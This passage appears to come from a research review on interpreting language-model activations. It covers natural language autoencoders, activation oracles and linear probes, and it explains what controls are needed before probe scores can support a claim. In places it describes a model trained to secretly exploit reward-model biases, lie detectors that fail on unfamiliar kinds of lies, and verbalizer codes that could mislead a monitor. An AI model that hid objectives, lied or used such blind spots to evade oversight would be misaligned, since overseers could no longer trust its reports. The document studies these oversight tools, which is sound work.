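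Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether the text describes it correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result, that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions. If the verbalizer consistently swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor swaps them back, a person who reads the descriptions learns the opposite of the truth, but every reconstruction score stays the same.

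The reward can also miss true and useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for activation vectors scaled to length 1. If the reconstructor outputs a vector u, also of length 1, its error is ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u. Let μ be the average of all the activation vectors that could have produced the description. The best choice of u points in the direction of μ, which gives an expected error of

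2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose four activation vectors are equally likely and point north, south, east and west. The description "east or west" rules out half of them, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so there is no reward for this information.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims in a description matter to a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 percent of the time. Reconstruction still worked when Dingeto paraphrased the description but collapsed when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend on the description's gist.

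In experiments with artificial data, Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false statements. Between 53 and 89 percent of the coded claims affected reconstruction when the reconstructor had been trained with the verbalizer, but only 8 to 23 percent did when it had been trained separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their autoencoders when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But a paraphrase usually keeps a false name or fact, so this test could miss the kind of code Dingeto describes.

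### How much do the descriptions invent?

Researchers call fluent but false details confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check them against the input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names and details. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer named a Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to repeated themes than to single statements.

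Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet from the description alone, a judge could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. The 76 to 93 percent range doesn't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model, because a true claim about the model's internal processing could also lack support in the text.

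Lek and colleagues then retrained autoencoders on three models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in the Claude models. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either case. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which an autoencoder initially trained on implausible claims reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although it made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

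Changing the reward can make descriptions more accurate. Lek and colleagues replaced the single reconstructed vector with a model of all the activations that fit a description, so that "east or west" would earn a reward. On Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78 to 61 percent. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. This method also can't directly correct claims about the model's internal processing, which the judge can't check.

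### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break, before the model began the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference Δ to the model's activations at the line break:

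h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activations entirely with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

This shows that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read a plan from the activations, because a vector for "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edit to the description didn't mention odd numbers, the output being measured. The model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description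 made the model choose odd numbers more often than a random vector did.

Even so, both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. A researcher could write a description by hand, edit it in the same way and obtain a similar vector. Comparing that vector with the one from the verbalizer's edited description would show how much the verbalizer's description contributes.

### A verbalizer that starts with the answer

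The same researchers used an autoencoder to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model had been trained partly on fake documents about biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit these biases secretly. AI agents using the autoencoder could discover the objective without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's descriptions sometimes included the name of the fictitious study from the fake documents.

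The autoencoder wasn't trained on the fake documents, but both of its parts started as copies of the model under investigation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that its starting weights therefore had implicit knowledge of the documents. An auditor may not mind, since the model under investigation has this knowledge either way. But if the verbalizer mentions the study, that doesn't show that the activations at that token contained information about it. One could test this by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the study, the information would be from the verbalizer's weights.

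The activation oracles in the secret-word experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because they weren't trained on the secrets. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes another risk, which is that when a verbalizer answers a question, its reading of the activations is hard to separate from its prior knowledge. The paper proposes having the verbalizer write a general description without seeing the question, then having a separate model answer from that description. Researchers can inspect the description, but the verbalizer may still have invented parts of it.

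### Confidence and blind spots

A verbalizer that could signal when it was guessing would be safer to use. Torrielli and colleagues asked their oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53 (0.5 is chance). One oracle gave "100" almost every time.

Other measures of confidence worked better. Sampling 20 answers and counting how often the most common one appeared gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. Having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words, instead of writing freely, gave an AUROC of at least 0.92 and raised accuracy to between 53 and 65 percent. So the activations contained more information than the oracles' written answers conveyed. But this scoring requires a list of candidates, which an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding doesn't have.

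Training on a particular model can also make an oracle worse at reading it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models each hiding one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word were right 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same hidden word were right 35 percent of the time. Some of these activations came from responses that gave hints, so the high scores partly reflect clues in the text.

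The word could still be read from inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information reached the oracles but didn't appear in their answers. One possible reason is that an oracle learns to ignore a word that is present throughout training, because the word doesn't help distinguish one correct answer from another. The effect was smaller when the target models had learned to refuse to discuss the secret, which made the word harder for every oracle to name.

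Natural language autoencoders also leave out information that simpler tools can find. Denamganaï gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then repeated the questions without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe detected the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training and better inputs didn't help, and suggested that the activations may contain little of this information. Denamganaï's probe result suggests that, at least in the other two models, the activations did contain the information and the descriptions left it out.

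## Which controls does each kind of claim need?

Researchers use probe scores to support four kinds of claim, which imply progressively more about the target model: that a detector works, that a property is readable from the activations, that the model computed the property, and that the model uses it. Each kind needs different controls.

| Claim | Controls | What a failed control would mean |
|---|---|---|
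| The detector works | Tests on new kinds of data; a classifier that reads only the text | If accuracy falls on new data, the detector works only on data like its training set. If the text classifier does as well, the detector may still work, but it doesn't need the activations. |
| The property is readable from these activations | Test items that share no words, topics or templates with the training items, or else a control task; a chance level measured with shuffled labels | The probe may have memorised its labels, or the score may be luck. |
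| The model computed the property | An untrained baseline; a strong input baseline; labels for a similar rule that the model has no reason to compute | The text may already have contained the property in an easy form, or the probe may have computed it. |
| The model uses the property | An intervention, compared with equally large changes in random directions; for a fitted intervention, the same fit on an untrained model | If behaviour doesn't change as predicted, there is no evidence of use. If the comparison works just as well, the effect may come from the size of the change or from the fitting. |

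No single rule covers all four claims. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model if and only if the probe does better than both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier trained on the words of the prompt. A probe on an untrained network can sometimes pass this test, so passing doesn't show that the model computed anything.

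A probe can also predict a property that isn't useful to the model. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the models' activations.

Interventions can also make a property look unused when the model does use it. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may persist after a property is erased because the model has a second copy or another route to the answer. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the property.

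### Why capacity hardly matters for a detector

A probe meant to flag lies should be judged by how well it does on the data it will be used on, which often differ from its training data. As long as the flags are right, it doesn't matter to the user whether the language model or the probe did the computing. Even a probe that learned the whole task from its labels would then be a good detector.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested lie detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the models either to be truthful or to deceive, and the models then judged whether simple statements were true. The detectors were small neural networks. Some received only the question and the reply as text, and others also received the model's word probabilities and activations. No statement appeared in both the training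 and test sets.

With text alone, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. With full access, it averaged 0.99. But the same detectors averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from their training data, such as denying knowledge of the answer to a harmful question. On one kind, where a model picks a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for Llama and Mistral were at chance (0.49 and 0.47).

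Too much capacity did not cause this failure. Making the detectors 25 times larger raised their AUROC by 0.023 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.030 on the new kinds. However, training detectors with access to hidden layers on more data slightly lowered their average score on the new kinds.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the activation-based detectors may have partly picked up the instruction to lie. The models had read the system prompt, so their activations could reflect it, but the text-only detectors never received it. A text classifier given the prompt would probably have scored close to 1. The activation-based detectors' higher scores therefore don't show that the activations contain anything about lying beyond the instruction.

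A text baseline can also show that a test is too easy. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark, a score based only on the similarity of the answer texts reached an AUROC of 0.98. Its prompts contain both the correct and the false answer, which a detector wouldn't have in real use. On HaluBench, where models answer freely, the similarity score was at chance, while two kinds of trained probe reached about 0.91. But the similarity score isn't trained, so a trained text classifier might have narrowed that gap.

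How much activations add depends on the property. Lee and Kondor found that word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For sentiment, which depends on how words combine, as in "not bad", word counts reached 0.83 and a probe reached 0.97. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe clearly beat a word-based classifier on datasets that neither had been trained on. Combining a probe with a language model that classified the text often worked better than either alone, which is useful for detection regardless of what it implies about the target model.

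### From "detects" to "believes"

Goyal and colleagues define a lie by behaviour. The model lies if, when told to deceive, it gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Other papers describe their probes in terms of belief. A figure caption in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that a trained probe can tell "if the LLM believes" a new statement. But the probe's labels record whether statements are true, so its accuracy shows that it can sort true statements from false ones and doesn't show what the LLM believes.

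von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, are more careful. They define a model's "default belief" as a position that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They then had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and tested eight earlier probes on the answers.

Most of the probes did well at first, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer came with a character's system prompt and every true one with the ordinary prompt, so a probe could infer the label from the prompt alone. When von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, several probes did much worse. One that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

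Another test used questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful. Truth and instruction-following usually go together in the data used to train such probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem. If a model follows its instructions in every training example, the label for "true" can be identical to the label for "the answer it was supposed to give".

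von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer wrongly, and it scored 0.976 with the shared character prompt. This is good evidence that it detects falsehoods in that setting. It is not evidence that the probe reads beliefs rather than facts, because they kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answers correctly. On those questions, default belief and truth have the same labels. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate the two. And if "belief" means something that guides what the model says, the claim also needs an intervention.

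### A worked example

Suppose a language model handles refund requests for a shop that accepts returns within 30 days. Each prompt contains today's date and a customer's email that names a product and its purchase date. Researchers want to know if the model computes whether a request is on time. They train a linear probe on one layer to classify requests as on time or late, using equal numbers of each. All the results below are invented.

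The probe correctly classifies 92 percent of 1,000 test emails, which follow different templates from the training emails, and 88 percent of chat messages, a format absent from its training data. If the shop only wants to flag late requests and receives only these two kinds of message, the researchers need no further tests, because they have a working detector.

For the control task, the researchers give each product a random label that stays the same in the training and test emails. Over ten random labelings, control accuracy ranges from 56 to 63 percent and averages 60, where guessing gives 50. Selectivity, the probe's 92 percent accuracy on the real task minus the control average, is 32 points. The probe can memorise a little about products, but not enough to explain its accuracy on the real task, so the researchers can say that the property is readable from the activations.

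Next, they fit the same probe to copies of the model with random weights, where it averages 67 percent. The other 25 points depend on the model's training, though not necessarily on anything it learned about refunds.

They also train a classifier on sentence vectors from a separate network that is given only the text, and it reaches 80 percent. Only the probe is right on 160 emails and only the text classifier is right on 40, so the probe leads by 12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 15. The probe can therefore extract the property from the activations more easily than this classifier can extract it from the text. The activations don't contain extra information, since a program that subtracts the two dates in the text would score 100 percent.

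However, if the activations hold the two dates as numbers, a linear probe can subtract one from the other by itself. To test this, the researchers relabel the emails using a 45-day limit, which no prompt mentions, rebalance the data and fit a new probe. It reaches 90 percent. They can no longer claim that this layer contains the model's verdict on the 30-day limit, because the probe does almost as well with a limit the model had no reason to apply. They can still say that the dates, or the time between them, are easy to read from the layer.

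Finally, they take pairs of emails, one on time and one late, and swap the part of the activations that lies along the original probe's direction. The model's decision switches as predicted in 35 percent of pairs, compared with 3 percent for equally large changes in random directions. The model therefore uses something along this direction when it decides on refunds. Together with the 45-day result, this suggests that the model uses the time since purchase and that a later layer compares that time with the limit. The researchers would have to probe later layers to check this.

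### When a probe finds nothing

A low score may only mean that the probe can't extract information that is present. A null result therefore needs a positive control, which is a similar task that the probe should be able to do if it works at all.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model represents the path it decides not to take. Gemma-4-31B was given the rules of a small maze and chose between two branches, A and B. Using the activations just before the answer, a probe had to pick the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. It succeeded only if it was right in both of two related mazes, which would happen 2.8 percent of the time by guessing. The probe succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. A baseline that used the model's choice and seven text features, but no activations, succeeded 19.5 percent of the time.

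This null result reflects a limit of the probe, so it isn't evidence that the model ignores the path it rejects. When Sion tested the same type of probe on easier tasks, it couldn't reliably identify even states given explicitly in the prompt. The probe represented each candidate by the input embeddings of its arbitrary label, without any context, and could not connect these to the activations.

Sion switched to the activations at the point where the model reads each label, and the probe improved. But each maze had only two states at the relevant step, so a probe could identify the chosen one and infer the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 81.8 percent, while the probe scored 68.8 percent.

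In redesigned mazes that ruled out this shortcut, the probe at first failed its positive control, scoring 39.9 percent when 80 percent was required, and Sion called the result inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, the probe identified the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates 88.6 percent of the time. It identified how the chosen path continued 75.6 percent of the time and how the rejected path continued 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

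This null result is more informative because the probe could decode comparable facts about the chosen path. But it covers only one type of probe and one ordering of the rules. When the rules that differed between mazes came earlier in the prompt, the probe reached 70.3 percent on the rejected path. Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations.

A positive control can also cover the whole experiment. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report changes that researchers make to their activations. It includes a model trained to report such changes, and the procedure should detect that model's ability.

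### When readable structure does not predict behaviour

If a probe measures knowledge that models rely on, we might expect models with higher probe scores to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this for syntax in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They trained three types of linear probe to recover dependency trees from 32 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then ran the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. For example, "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" is correct, and the same sentence with "donates" is not. A model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

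None of the three types of probe significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP. Of the test's 13 grammatical phenomena, they significantly predicted accuracy on only one, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result because a control probe's scores predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. That probe was trained to recover similarities between word embeddings, which involves no syntax.

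They also compared probes and models sentence by sentence. For four difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the probe found the grammatical link that matters, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of the sets, the probe's success matched the model's in only 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models, roughly the rate expected if the two were unrelated.

With only 32 models, the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. The figures for the standard syntax probe imply a correlation of about 0.28 with overall accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57. Agarwal and colleagues also overstate their finding when they say it preempts the question of whether models use the probed structure. All 32 models might use syntax trees and differ on BLiMP for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. But the results show that a good probe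 score is a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar directly.

### Splits, repeated draws and intervals

Training and test data should not share topics, templates or anything else that might recur across items. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) often fits a probe on one grammatical phenomenon and tests it on another. Recurring templates also make results less certain than they would be with the same number of independent items. In the refund example, suppose the 1,000 test emails come from 25 templates, with 40 emails each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The interval for the probe's 12-point lead is then about 6 to 18 points, instead of about 9 to 15. Resampling whole templates instead of single emails accounts for this correlation.

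The wording of prompts can matter more than the number of items. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on ordinary prompts. Noël tried 36 combinations of wording on four models of different sizes. Depending on the wording, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. Testing more wordings would have made the comparison between models more reliable, while adding test items would barely have helped.

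Researchers should also draw several sets of control labels, since one random set may happen to be easy to fit. Even if none of k probes trained on shuffled labels matches the real one, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k + 1), which is 9 percent for 10 draws and 0.5 percent for the 200 draws in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video, warns against controls that cannot fail. At the input layer, the token it probed was the same for every version of a question, so a probe there had to score exactly 0.5. This check can reveal a bug in the code, but it doesn't measure what the probe can learn.

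The chance rate is easy to miscalculate when test items are related. For the redesigned mazes, Sion first assumed that a guessing probe would be right on both members of a pair 25 percent of the time. But the correct answer switched between the two mazes, so a probe whose guesses also switched would be right on both half the time. In a simulation, the original rule counted such a probe as successful every time. Sion corrected the rule before collecting the activations.

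A claim that depends on one score being higher than another needs a confidence interval for the difference. In the first maze experiment, the probe trailed the baseline by 17.4 points, with an interval from 12.9 to 22.0. Studies that test many properties also need a stricter threshold for each. Agarwal and colleagues applied such a correction across their 13 phenomena.

Finally, researchers should fix the layer and the probe's settings before they use the test data. For the redesigned mazes, Sion used separate data to choose the layer that scored best on the positive control, so the choice could not inflate the result for the rejected path. Some of Goyal and colleagues' charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which favours settings whose results vary most from run to run. Their averages over all 64 runs are a safer basis for comparison.
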